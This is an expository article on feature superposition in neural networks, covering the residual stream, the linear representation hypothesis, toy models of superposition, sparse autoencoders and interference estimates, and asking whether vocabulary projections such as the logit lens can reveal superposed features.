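# Feature superposition in neural networks and whether vocabulary projections can expose it

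## Features, directions and a language model's output vocabulary

Feature superposition occurs when a layer of a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is roughly a property that the network represents, such as the language of a passage or whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Superposition matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of trained networks, because features that share dimensions are hard to tell apart. Vocabulary projections, a family of tools in that field, describe a language model's internal numbers using the words the model can output. The simplest is the logit lens. How much these projections can show about superposed features depends on how a language model turns text into numbers and numbers back into text.

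### One token through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position computes a probability for every token that could come next. For example, a good model gives "were" a high probability after "Yesterday the keys on the table".

A language model's embedding matrix holds one vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the vocabulary. Given the token "table", the model starts by copying out its vector. This becomes the first state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets layers pass information to one another.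 The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Each layer makes two additions. The attention block moves information between positions. Each of its heads computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted sum of their transformed vectors, and adds the result at the current position. In this way the vector at "table" can come to carry the fact that the subject, "keys", is plural. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, also called the feedforward block) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, typically into a space four times as large, applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original size. A common choice of nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. If $h_\ell$ is the residual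 stream after layer $\ell$, then

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The final state of the residual stream is the embedding plus everything the attention and MLP blocks have added. Each layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer's output cancels it.

The equations leave out normalisation, which controls the size of the vectors. Modern models normalise the input of each block and the final state of the stream. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, used in models such as Llama 2, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

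After the final normalisation the model multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token. The product is one score per token, and these scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit $z_t$ and dividing by the total:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}.$$

A token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. Since the final state is a sum and $W_U$ acts linearly, the logits are a sum too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use this to measure how much each attention head and each MLP block contributes directly to a given token's logit. This decomposition is exact only if one holds the scaling factor of the final normalisation fixed.

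Despite its name, the unembedding $W_U$ generally does not undo the embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. Such a model can at best approximate how often one token follows another, so that "Barack" raises the score of "Obama". A token's row in $W_U$ is a direction for predicting that token next, which need not resemble the direction for having just read it.

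### Readings along a direction

An activation is the vector of numbers a network produces at one layer and one token position. The dot product measures an activation along a direction by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. If the direction has length 1, the dot product is how far the activation extends in that direction. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

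Suppose a model had a residual stream of only two dimensions, with "the subject is plural" along (0.6, 0.8) and "the sentence is about the past" along (−0.8, 0.6). Both directions have length 1, and their dot product is zero, so they stand at right angles. Let the example sentence have plurality at strength 2 and pastness at strength 1. The activation is then

$$h = 2\,(0.6,\ 0.8) + 1\,(-0.8,\ 0.6) = (0.4,\ 2.2).$$

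Reading along the plural direction gives 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 2.2 = 2, and reading along the past direction gives −0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 2.2 = 1, which are exactly the strengths the two features started with.

A logit is the same kind of reading, taken along a token's row of $W_U$. Let the toy model have four output tokens, and let the row for "were" be the sum of the plural and past directions, with the other three rows built from the same two directions by changing signs. Ignoring normalisation, the model's output is:

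| Token | Row of $W_U$ | Logit | Cosine with $h$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| were | (−0.2, 1.4) | 3 | 0.95 | 86.5% |
| are | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 | 0.32 | 11.7% |
| was | (−1.4, −0.2) | −1 | −0.32 | 1.6% |
| is | (0.2, −1.4) | −3 | −0.95 | 0.2% |

The logit of "were" is the plural reading plus the past reading, 2 + 1 = 3. That score alone does not show which of the two properties produced it. Separating them also requires the logit of "are", which is 2 − 1 = 1. A row's length also affects its logit. If the row for "are" were four times as long, its logit would be 4, higher than that of "were", although its cosine with the activation would still be 0.32.

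### Neurons and other directions

The two entries of the activation, 0.4 and 2.2, are its coordinates along the axes, and neither equals the strength of either property. The second coordinate increases with both plurality and pastness. The word "neuron", used broadly, means one such coordinate. Ferrando and colleagues use it only for the values that come out of the nonlinear function inside an MLP block, and call the coordinates of other vectors "units" or "dimensions". A direction is more general because it can be any weighted combination of coordinates, and each axis is a special case.

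The narrower usage makes sense because the nonlinear function inside an MLP block acts on each coordinate separately. This sets the axes apart from all other directions and can encourage features to line up with them. Researchers say that such a space has a privileged basis. Apart from details of normalisation, the residual stream has no privileged basis. One could rotate it and adjust the matrices on either side to match, and the model would behave identically even though every coordinate had changed. A single coordinate of the residual stream is therefore unpromising to interpret, and most work on the stream looks for directions instead.

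Many neurons in trained networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. This can happen even when a network has enough dimensions to give every feature its own orthogonal direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the example of two features that lie on the two axes of a plane and are both rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and the rotation loses no information. The toy model above likewise has two features, two dimensions, and two neurons that each mix the features.

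### What researchers mean by a feature

The word "feature" has no agreed definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which prompted most of the current work on the subject, Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three. The first is any function of the input, but this would make "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat". The second is any property that humans understand, but this excludes properties that only a network has learned, such as a chemical structure that AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, might discover before anyone understood it. They wrote the paper with the third in mind, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply to an actual network.

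Later definitions differ over what a feature is. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) defines it as any concept or relation in the input that researchers try to measure in a network's internal representations or manipulate through them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. The first definition concerns what a network represents, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) calls the content, a term borrowed from philosophy. The second concerns the part of the network that represents it, which philosophers call the vehicle. For example, if the content is the Golden Gate Bridge, the vehicle is a direction along which activations grow when the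 text is about the bridge.

It is least confusing to use "feature" for the property and "direction" for the vector that represents it. A list of words printed next to an activation may then indicate the activation's content, but it doesn't identify which direction carries that content. Williams and colleagues also question whether a network has a single correct decomposition into features. If several decompositions work equally well for different purposes, a method that "recovers the features" has recovered one useful set of them.

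### The linear representation hypothesis

Treating features as directions is itself an assumption, and it goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. In its usual form it holds that the activation for an input $x$ is approximately a sum of fixed directions,

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, w_j,$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the strength of feature $j$ on that input and $w_j$ is its direction. Only the step from strengths to activation has to be linear. The strength itself may depend on the text in a very complicated way, as "the subject is plural" does.

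The idea that features are directions draws heavily on work with word embeddings. In 2013, researchers found that taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues also argue that linear representations suit the architecture, since most of a network's computation consists of linear maps. A neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in one step, whereas a feature in some other format would take several.

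The strong version of the hypothesis is that networks represent all their features as directions. It is very probably wrong. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples. The best known is the days of the week, which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange around a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers. The weak version, that networks represent some features as directions, has plenty of support, but no counterexample can refute it because it doesn't specify which features it covers.

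Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim about linear representation to specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the inputs. For example, researchers studied OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. They trained linear probes, classifiers that take a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, to identify the colour of the stone on each square from the model's activations. These probes were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate. When the researchers instead trained probes to identify whether a stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99 per cent at the fourth of seven layers. So whether the board's representation looked linear depended on the choice of feature. Training data also matters. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found linear structure for relations whose terms often occur together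 in the training text, such as country and capital, but not for rarer pairings such as company and chief executive.

A successful probe also does not show that the model uses what the probe found. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses the phrase "The keys on the table" to distinguish probing from steering. A direction probes for the plural if readings along it predict whether the subject is plural, and it steers toward the plural if adding it to the activation raises the probability of "are" relative to "is". A direction that does one may not do the other, but some do both. In several chat models, a single direction in the residual stream predicts whether the model will refuse a request and can also be used to turn refusal on or off.

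*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) splits the hypothesis into linear representation and linear access. Linear representation means that features enter the activation as a sum of directions, and linear access means that a linear reading can also recover their strengths. Both hold in the toy model because its directions are at right angles. If a third feature were added in the same plane, the activation could still be a sum of directions, but no set of linear readings could recover all three strengths exactly for every combination of values.

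### Output words as directions

Real models seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Levine describes a network with thousands of dimensions per layer that appears to represent millions of concepts. Anyone who wants to read those concepts has to find their directions first, and the trained weights don't label them. The rows of $W_U$ are a partial exception. They are directions in the same space as the residual stream, each corresponds to a word or piece of a word, and the model computes the dot product of the final residual stream vector with every row whenever it predicts a token.

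There are reasons to be cautious about interpreting a single vocabulary projection. The mathematical results that tie linear structure to the unembedding cover only the last activation, which $W_U$ multiplies. In experiments, as Lee and colleagues point out, linear probes and steering tend to work best in the middle layers, and there is no settled explanation for the difference. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues also found that in models with a large residual stream, the embeddings and unembeddings lie mostly within a small fraction of its dimensions, leaving the rest free for other information. These results leave open whether a model's output words can be used to read its features when it has more features than dimensions.

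## What superposition is and what it is not

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, the feature directions overlap, and one can still recover the features from the activation. Without the last condition, the idea would be trivial, because even a plane contains unlimited directions. A network gains nothing from adding a hundred features to a two-dimensional activation if no later layer can recover which ones are present.

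### A two-part test

The formal definition starts from the additive model in the previous section:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i\, w_i.$$

The layer has $m$ dimensions and represents $d$ features, with strengths $f_i$ and directions $w_i$ as before. Shi and colleagues use a definition with two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with the direction of at least one other feature in the set, meaning that their dot product is not zero. There must also be a single decoder, a function that estimates all the strengths from $h$, that reads every feature back to within a chosen tolerance. The measure of success is

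$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i - \hat f_i)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f_i)},$$

where $\hat f_i$ is the decoder's estimate. It equals 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that always guesses the feature's average strength. A tolerance of 0.05 requires at least 0.95 for every feature.

Two features whose directions are 60 degrees apart in a plane meet both conditions. Their directions overlap, but solving two equations in two unknowns recovers both strengths exactly. Showing that a layer holds more features than dimensions therefore also requires counting the features. Shi and colleagues divide the number of features that one decoder can read by the number of dimensions, and only a ratio above one shows that the layer holds more features than dimensions.

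The smallest case with such a ratio has two features in one dimension. One feature adds 1 to the activation and the other subtracts 1, so $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder can recover the first feature from positive values of $h$ and the second from negative values. It fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and $h$ is 0, just as it is when neither is present. If each feature is independently present on 1 per cent of inputs, $R^2$ is 0.99 for both. If each is present on 20 per cent, it falls to 0.75. These scores require a nonlinear decoder, because a linear one cannot exceed 0.5, however rare the features are.

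The additive model excludes some other ways of saving space. Elhage and colleagues describe a scheme that rounds one number and stores a second in the leftover digits. This packs two values into one dimension, but the result is not a sum of directions. They doubt that networks use this scheme widely, because a network would have to unpack the numbers before using them.

### Room for nearly orthogonal directions

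A space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another. If small overlaps are acceptable, the number grows exponentially with $m$, because the dot product of two random directions is a sum of many small positive and negative terms that mostly cancel. The typical cosine similarity between two random directions is about $1/\sqrt{m}$. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.016, or an angle of about 89 degrees.

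Large overlaps are very rare. The probability that two random directions have a cosine above $\varepsilon$ in absolute value is at most $2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. Among $N$ random directions there are about $N^2/2$ pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is below $N^2 e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. As long as this is less than one, some choice of $N$ directions has no such pair. Solving for $N$ shows that at least

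$$N = e^{m\varepsilon^2/4}$$

directions fit. With 4,096 dimensions and cosines of at most 0.1, the formula guarantees room for about 28,000 directions. With 8,192 dimensions it guarantees about 780 million, because doubling the width squares the number.

However, the overlaps can't all be zero. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses a classical result, the Welch–Rankin bound, under which the largest absolute cosine among $d$ directions in $m$ dimensions is at least $\sqrt{(d-m)/(m(d-1))}$. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, at least one pair must have an absolute cosine of about 0.016 or more.

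Room for many directions also doesn't guarantee that their sums can be read back. In an example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues, red, green and blue lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, which is as far apart as three directions can be. A dark red (one third red, no green or blue) then has the same coordinates as a salmon (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue), because equal amounts of the three colours cancel. If a colour may contain at most two of the three, each point in the plane stands for exactly one colour. Superposition similarly depends on only a few of the many features being active at once.

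### The toy model of 2022

Interpretability researchers had already suggested superposition as an explanation for polysemantic neurons when Elhage and colleagues set out to produce it in a network whose features they knew. They imagined a large network with one neuron for each feature and asked whether a smaller layer could store the same values. Their toy model compresses a list of feature strengths $f$ into a short vector and then tries to reconstruct the list:

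$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b), \qquad L = \sum_f \sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat f_i)^2.$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions. Multiplying $h$ by $W^{\top}$ gives the dot product of $h$ with each direction, and the bias $b$ adds one learned number per feature before the ReLU. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make the loss $L$ small.

The researchers generated the inputs artificially. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, which they call its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random strength between 0 and 1. The importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ adds to the loss. For example, in a network that classifies dog breeds, a floppy-ear detector would matter more than most other features.

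In one experiment, *Toy Models of Superposition* used 20 features and 5 dimensions, and made each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When features were common, the network gave the five most important ones a dimension each and ignored the rest. As features became rarer, it began to store more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The less important features shared dimensions first, and when features were very rare, all of them did. Without the ReLU, the network always stored only the five most important features.

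The loss explains the difference. For inputs in which a single feature is active at strength 1, it is

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 + b_i)\big)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j + b_j)^2.$$

The first sum is the loss from leaving features out. The second is the loss from interference, the false readings that an active feature causes on absent ones. Because of the ReLU, negative interference adds no loss on these inputs, and a slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference. Without the ReLU, every overlap adds to the loss, and representing an extra feature never lowers the total.

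In the best-known result, a network has two dimensions in which to represent five features of different importance. At zero sparsity it represents only the two most important features, at right angles. At 80 per cent sparsity it represents four, as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent it represents all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

The pentagon's five features, labeled A to E in order around the circle, have directions 72 degrees apart. If each direction has a squared length of 1.45 and each bias is −0.45, the output is exactly right when only one feature is active, at full strength.

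| Feature | Dot product, only A active | Output | Dot product, A and C active | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.45 | 1 | 0.28 | 0 |
| B | 0.45 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| C | −1.17 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| D | −1.17 | 0 | −0.72 | 0 |
| E | 0.45 | 0 | −0.72 | 0 |

When A and C are both active, their sum points along B, so the network outputs B, which is absent, and misses A and C. Two or more of the five features are active together on only about 8 per cent of inputs at 90 per cent sparsity, 26 per cent at 80 per cent sparsity, and all of them at zero sparsity. The trained networks use a smaller bias than the one in the table, because a bias that suits full-strength features makes the outputs for weak ones too low or zero.

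Elhage and colleagues also found that networks can switch abruptly from one arrangement to another. They trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying how rare the features were and making the second anywhere from a tenth to ten times as important as the first. Depending on these two settings, the network stored only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions. Calculating the loss for each option directly predicted similar boundaries, with a sudden jump from one option to another.

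In a model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the feature directions formed small geometric figures. The share of a dimension that a feature takes up is its squared length divided by the sum of all features' squared overlaps with its direction. This share is one half for a feature in an opposite pair, two thirds in a triangle, and two fifths in a pentagon.

Which features share a dimension depends on how often they occur together. Features that always occurred together tended to get orthogonal directions, while those that never did tended to get opposite ones. In a network with ten dimensions and two groups of ten co-occurring features, the directions within each group were nearly orthogonal. The paper raises only the possibility that language models do the same, in which case features that tend to appear in the same passage would interfere less than if their directions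 were random.

### What later work kept and revised

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results, and the paper includes their comments. Redwood found that the boundaries between arrangements depend on the nonlinear function. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly. He also found another solution for when both features are common and important, in which they point the same way.

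Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less sure that its geometry would, and later toy models support their caution. Shi and colleagues report that a model with a quadratic objective can put many features into one large block, whereas the original model forms small figures, and that models trained on correlated features form clusters and circles. The pentagon therefore depends on the loss and the kind of data used.

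The definition has changed too. In 2022 the criterion was that the matrix $W^{\top}W$ has no inverse, which means that some feature directions are combinations of others. It did not require that the features be recoverable. The two-part test adds that requirement, so whether a model has superposition also depends on how common the features are and what kind of decoder is allowed.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues keep the original formula, $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wf + b)$, but let each feature be either present or absent. They ask whether the output is positive for exactly the features that are present, rather than how small the average error can be. They prove that it is, with high probability, if the directions overlap little and are evenly spread, and if the expected number of present features is at most of the order of $m/\log d$. For the most regular arrangements of directions, the output is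 correct for every combination of up to about $\sqrt{m}$ features. With $m = 4{,}096$ dimensions and $d = 1{,}000{,}000$ features, these limits are roughly 300 and 64 features, before constant factors. In both settings the suitable biases are slightly negative, as in the trained toy models.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 rare features, and the neurons ended up sharing the work. This suggested that networks can compute with superposed features as well as store them, a claim that has since been disputed. Shi and colleagues describe a similar experiment by other researchers, in which a network with 50 neurons was trained to apply ReLU to each of 100 features. It did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and dropped the rest. A follow-up traced this advantage to an accidental mixing of the features in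 the target, and the advantage disappeared without the mixing. In a third study, also without the mixing, a network trained on squared error handled half the features and dropped the others. When the loss was the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors much more heavily, the network learned to share neurons between features. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Training can therefore produce shared computation, but in this task it did so only with a suitable loss.

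### Mixed neurons, shared factors and lists of words

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, though people often treat polysemantic neurons as a sign of it. The 45-degree rotation in the previous section makes every neuron polysemantic but keeps the feature directions at right angles, so rotating the axes back undoes the mixing. No rotation can do this for the pentagon, because its feature directions aren't at right angles and rotating the axes leaves the dot products between them unchanged.

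Training can also mix features on a neuron by accident, which researchers call incidental polysemanticity. The networks in the experiments that Shi and colleagues describe had enough neurons to give every feature its own, but the random starting weights happened to favour the same neuron for several features. Noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activations then preserved the arrangement. Judging polysemanticity by eye adds uncertainty, because researchers found that the inputs that most strongly activate random directions form coherent patterns about as often as those that most strongly activate trained neurons.

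Composition differs from superposition, though the two are easy to confuse because both let a few units represent many things. Elhage and colleagues borrow an example from neuroscience in which four shapes and four colours combine into sixteen coloured shapes. A network with four shape neurons and four colour neurons can represent any of the sixteen. It has eight features in eight dimensions, so nothing is in superposition. A network that gave each of the sixteen items its own pattern across four neurons would use superposition, and the items would interfere if several appeared at once.

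The same question arises when someone counts a language model's concepts. "French legal text" could be a feature of its own or just the sum of "French" and "legal text". A thousand features can form almost half a million pairs, so a model can distinguish far more concepts than it has dimensions while all its basic features remain orthogonal. Telling the two cases apart requires checking whether the activation for "French legal text" contains anything beyond that sum.

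A vocabulary projection can list several words for one activation without superposition. In the toy example from the previous section, both "were" and "are" received positive logits, although the model had only two orthogonal features in two dimensions. A single feature such as "the subject is plural" can raise the scores of many words. Several orthogonal features may also be active together, or the model may assign similar probabilities to several continuations. The rows of $W_U$ can also overlap, so that similar words score highly together. None of these causes requires more features than dimensions. Conversely, a layer could hold millions of features in superposition and still produce a single dominant word when only one of them is active.

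Superposition is a property of all the directions a layer uses across inputs, whereas a list of words describes one activation. An activation can be a sum of several features without superposition, since every additive representation produces such sums. Establishing superposition from word lists would require showing that the words correspond to separate features, that the features' directions overlap, and that a single decoder can recover more features than the layer has dimensions.

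### Evidence from trained language models

No one has carried out that full count in a large language model, and Barez and colleagues describe superposition there as a hypothesis. The simplest argument for it is that language models presumably have fewer neurons than people they store information about. As Elhage and colleagues point out, these include people of very modest prominence, who might come up less than once in a million tokens. The toy model would put features this numerous and rare into superposition, although a language model could instead represent a person by combining a name, a profession and a few other properties.

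The toy model also fits observations of neurons in real networks. Elhage and colleagues note that networks often contain clean and polysemantic neurons in the same layer, as their toy networks do. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, the share of polysemantic neurons rises in later layers, where features are more specific and so probably rarer. But these observations are about neurons and could have other causes. Elhage and colleagues also predict less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their neurons on each token. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

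Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that comes closer, on Pythia, a family of open language models. The researchers looked in the early layers for neurons that respond to particular two-word compounds. Individual neurons responded to a compound but also to unrelated phrases. For one compound, summing the activations of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from other combinations of its words. This is expected if the model spreads features over shared neurons and the interference cancels in the sum. However, the researchers did not try to show that there were more features than neurons, and the compound could itself be a combination of finer features.

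The way loss falls with model size is further evidence. In one toy model of strong superposition, loss falls in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the layer's width, and researchers found that the loss of open language models falls roughly as $m^{-0.91}$. They counted each vocabulary token as a feature and examined only the output end of the models, so the result provides little evidence about the middle layers.

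The largest feature counts come from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions. Fewer than 300 directions were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Many had clear meanings, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in code. But in the largest dictionary, 65 per cent of the directions were dead, meaning they were never active on a set of 10 million tokens.

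That still leaves around 12 million directions, probably far more than the layer's width, which Anthropic has not published. But the number of dictionary entries is not a count of the model's features. The researchers chose the size of the dictionary and assumed superposition from the start. Dictionary training also favors using few directions at a time, so it can create a single entry for "red square" even if the model represents a red square by combining "red" and "square".

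Interpretable dictionary entries don't prove superposition either. Barez and colleagues point out that dictionary learning can recover interpretable features even without superposition, since a method that looks for rarely active directions can find rotated orthogonal features just as well as overlapping ones. Its success shows that the directions it finds describe the activations better than the original axes do, which would be true in both cases.

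Even the advantage over the original axes is now in doubt for some layers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons form as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. It used the neurons directly to trace circuits, the sets of connected components that produce a behaviour. This weakens the argument that neurons are too mixed to be useful and that superposition must be the reason. The result has less bearing on the residual stream, which has fewer dimensions than the MLP's hidden layer and no privileged basis.

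### Features that are not single directions

Another objection is to the additive model itself, which gives every feature one direction and one strength. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, which does not fit this description well. Mistral 7B also appears to use such circles. Shi and colleagues report that its answers to two sets of templated questions changed when researchers replaced the part of the activation that lies in the circle's plane. Language models also represent some quantities along curves, and a sparse autoencoder breaks such a curve into separate directions.

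Whether the weekdays are in superposition depends on whether they are seven features or one. If they are seven, they are in superposition, much like the pentagon, because they share two dimensions. A decoder can still recover them because usually only one day is active at a time. If the day of the week is a single circular feature, it has its own plane and need not overlap with anything. The order of the days favours the circular interpretation, since independent features would not be expected to follow the calendar. But correlated one-directional features can also form a circle when a network compresses them into a small layer, so the interpretation remains contested.

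Features can be in superposition even if some of them are not single directions. Two features that each occupy a plane can overlap just as two directions can, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite work that uses sparse dictionaries to find such higher-dimensional features. These features do undermine the simple comparison of the number of directions with the number of dimensions, because a single curved feature can account for many entries in a dictionary.

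## Reading one direction when many directions overlap

In the toy model with two features at right angles, the dot product of the activation with a feature's direction gave exactly that feature's strength. This no longer works when directions overlap. Substituting $h = \sum_j f_j w_j$ into the dot product gives

$$w_i \cdot h \;=\; f_i\,\lVert w_i\rVert^2 \;+\; \sum_{j\neq i} f_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j).$$

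The first term is what a researcher wants to measure, and it equals the strength of feature $i$ if the direction has length 1. The sum is the interference from every other feature. Each adds its strength multiplied by the overlap between its direction and $w_i$, so inactive features add nothing, and active ones raise or lower the reading depending on the sign of the overlap. Interference changes from one input to the next even though the directions stay fixed.

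### Two active features in the pentagon

If all five directions in the previous section's pentagon have length 1, neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31 and all other pairs have a dot product of −0.81. If A and its neighbour B are both active at strength 1, the reading along A is 1 + 0.31 = 1.31 instead of 1.

| Direction read | Part due to A | Part due to B | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
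| A | 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| B | 0.31 | 1 | 1.31 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.81 | −1.62 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |

The reading for A is almost a third too high, but you can't tell this from that reading alone, because A active by itself at strength 1.31 would give the same number. The readings for the other directions can distinguish the two cases. If only A were active at that strength, the reading for E would be 0.40 rather than −0.50.

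Even all five readings are sometimes not enough to determine which features are active. As in the previous section, A and C together look like B. At strength 1 each, they produce exactly the same activation as B alone at strength 0.62, so if both situations can occur, no method of reading the activation can tell them apart.

### A hundred features in 4,096 dimensions

In a wide layer each overlap can be tiny, but many features may be active at once, so the overlaps can add up. To estimate the effect roughly, suppose that a layer has 4,096 dimensions and that its feature directions are random and of length 1. On some input, 100 features are active, all at strength 1, and another 100,000 are inactive. These assumptions do not describe any particular model.

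Each overlap has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, the 0.016 from the previous section, and interference adds up 100 of them. Since they are independent, their variances add, and the standard deviation of the sum is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{100/4096} \approx 0.16.$$

The reading is therefore about 1 ± 0.16 for an active feature and about 0 ± 0.16 for an inactive one. Vompa (2026) derives this variance in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, and also shows that with $k$ active features of strength at most 1 in $m$ dimensions, the probability that interference exceeds $t$ in either direction is at most $2e^{-mt^2/(2k)}$.

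Suppose a researcher picks one feature in advance and counts it as present if its reading is above 0.5. That threshold is 3.2 standard deviations from both 0 and 1, so the answer is wrong only about 0.07 per cent of the time. If the researcher instead applies the threshold to every feature, the same error rate produces about 69 false alarms among the 100,000 inactive ones. Four in ten of the roughly 169 features on the resulting list are then wrong.

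The largest false reading is much bigger than 0.16. On average, the largest of $N$ such readings is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which is 0.75 for 100,000 candidates. Its typical value is around 0.69. The weakest of the 100 real features typically has a reading of about 0.61, so about five absent features rank above it.

This makes a ranked list riskier than a single probe. For a feature picked in advance, a false reading of 0.69 or more has a probability of about 5 in a million, so such a reading is strong evidence that the feature is present. But in a list of 100,000 candidates, the top reading would be about 0.69 by chance, even if the list included none of the active features. This matters when the candidates are vocabulary tokens, since an active feature may have no token of its own.

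The order of the real features is also unreliable. All 100 have the same strength in this example, but their readings would range from about 0.6 to 1.4, and only interference would determine their ranking. A weaker feature, active at strength 0.3, would typically rank below about 2,700 absent ones.

Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes most of the errors. One or two absent features still pass, and about one real feature is missed. But choosing this threshold requires knowing the noise level and how strong the features are, which researchers studying a trained model usually don't know.

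Vompa also calculates how wide a layer must be for every reading to be accurate at once. With $d$ features in total, the probability that any reading is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $\delta$ if

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}.$$

For 100 active features out of about 100,000, an error of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1 per cent, the required width is about 13,400 dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the limit is about 30 active features. Doubling the number of active features would double the required width, while ten times as many candidates would raise it by only 14 per cent. Vompa tested the theory in simulations with up to 24 active features and 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials per setting. A normal approximation like the one used here predicted the failure rate closely when failures were rare.

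### Overlaps that are not random

Trained networks do not choose their directions at random, so actual interference may be better or worse than this estimate. What matters is how much two directions overlap and how often the features are active together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, combine these in a measure they call effective interference:

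$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}.$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the dot product of the two directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is how often both features are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their strengths when they are. Two directions with a large overlap cause no interference if their features are never active together. Because $I_{ij}$ is an average, a pair that often interferes slightly can have the same $I_{ij}$ as a pair that rarely interferes but interferes strongly when it does, and only the second pair produces readings that are far off.

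Costa and Tolooshams trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The most constrained designs reduced overlap specifically among features that were active together. Less constrained designs kept some overlaps in which active features raised each other's readings.

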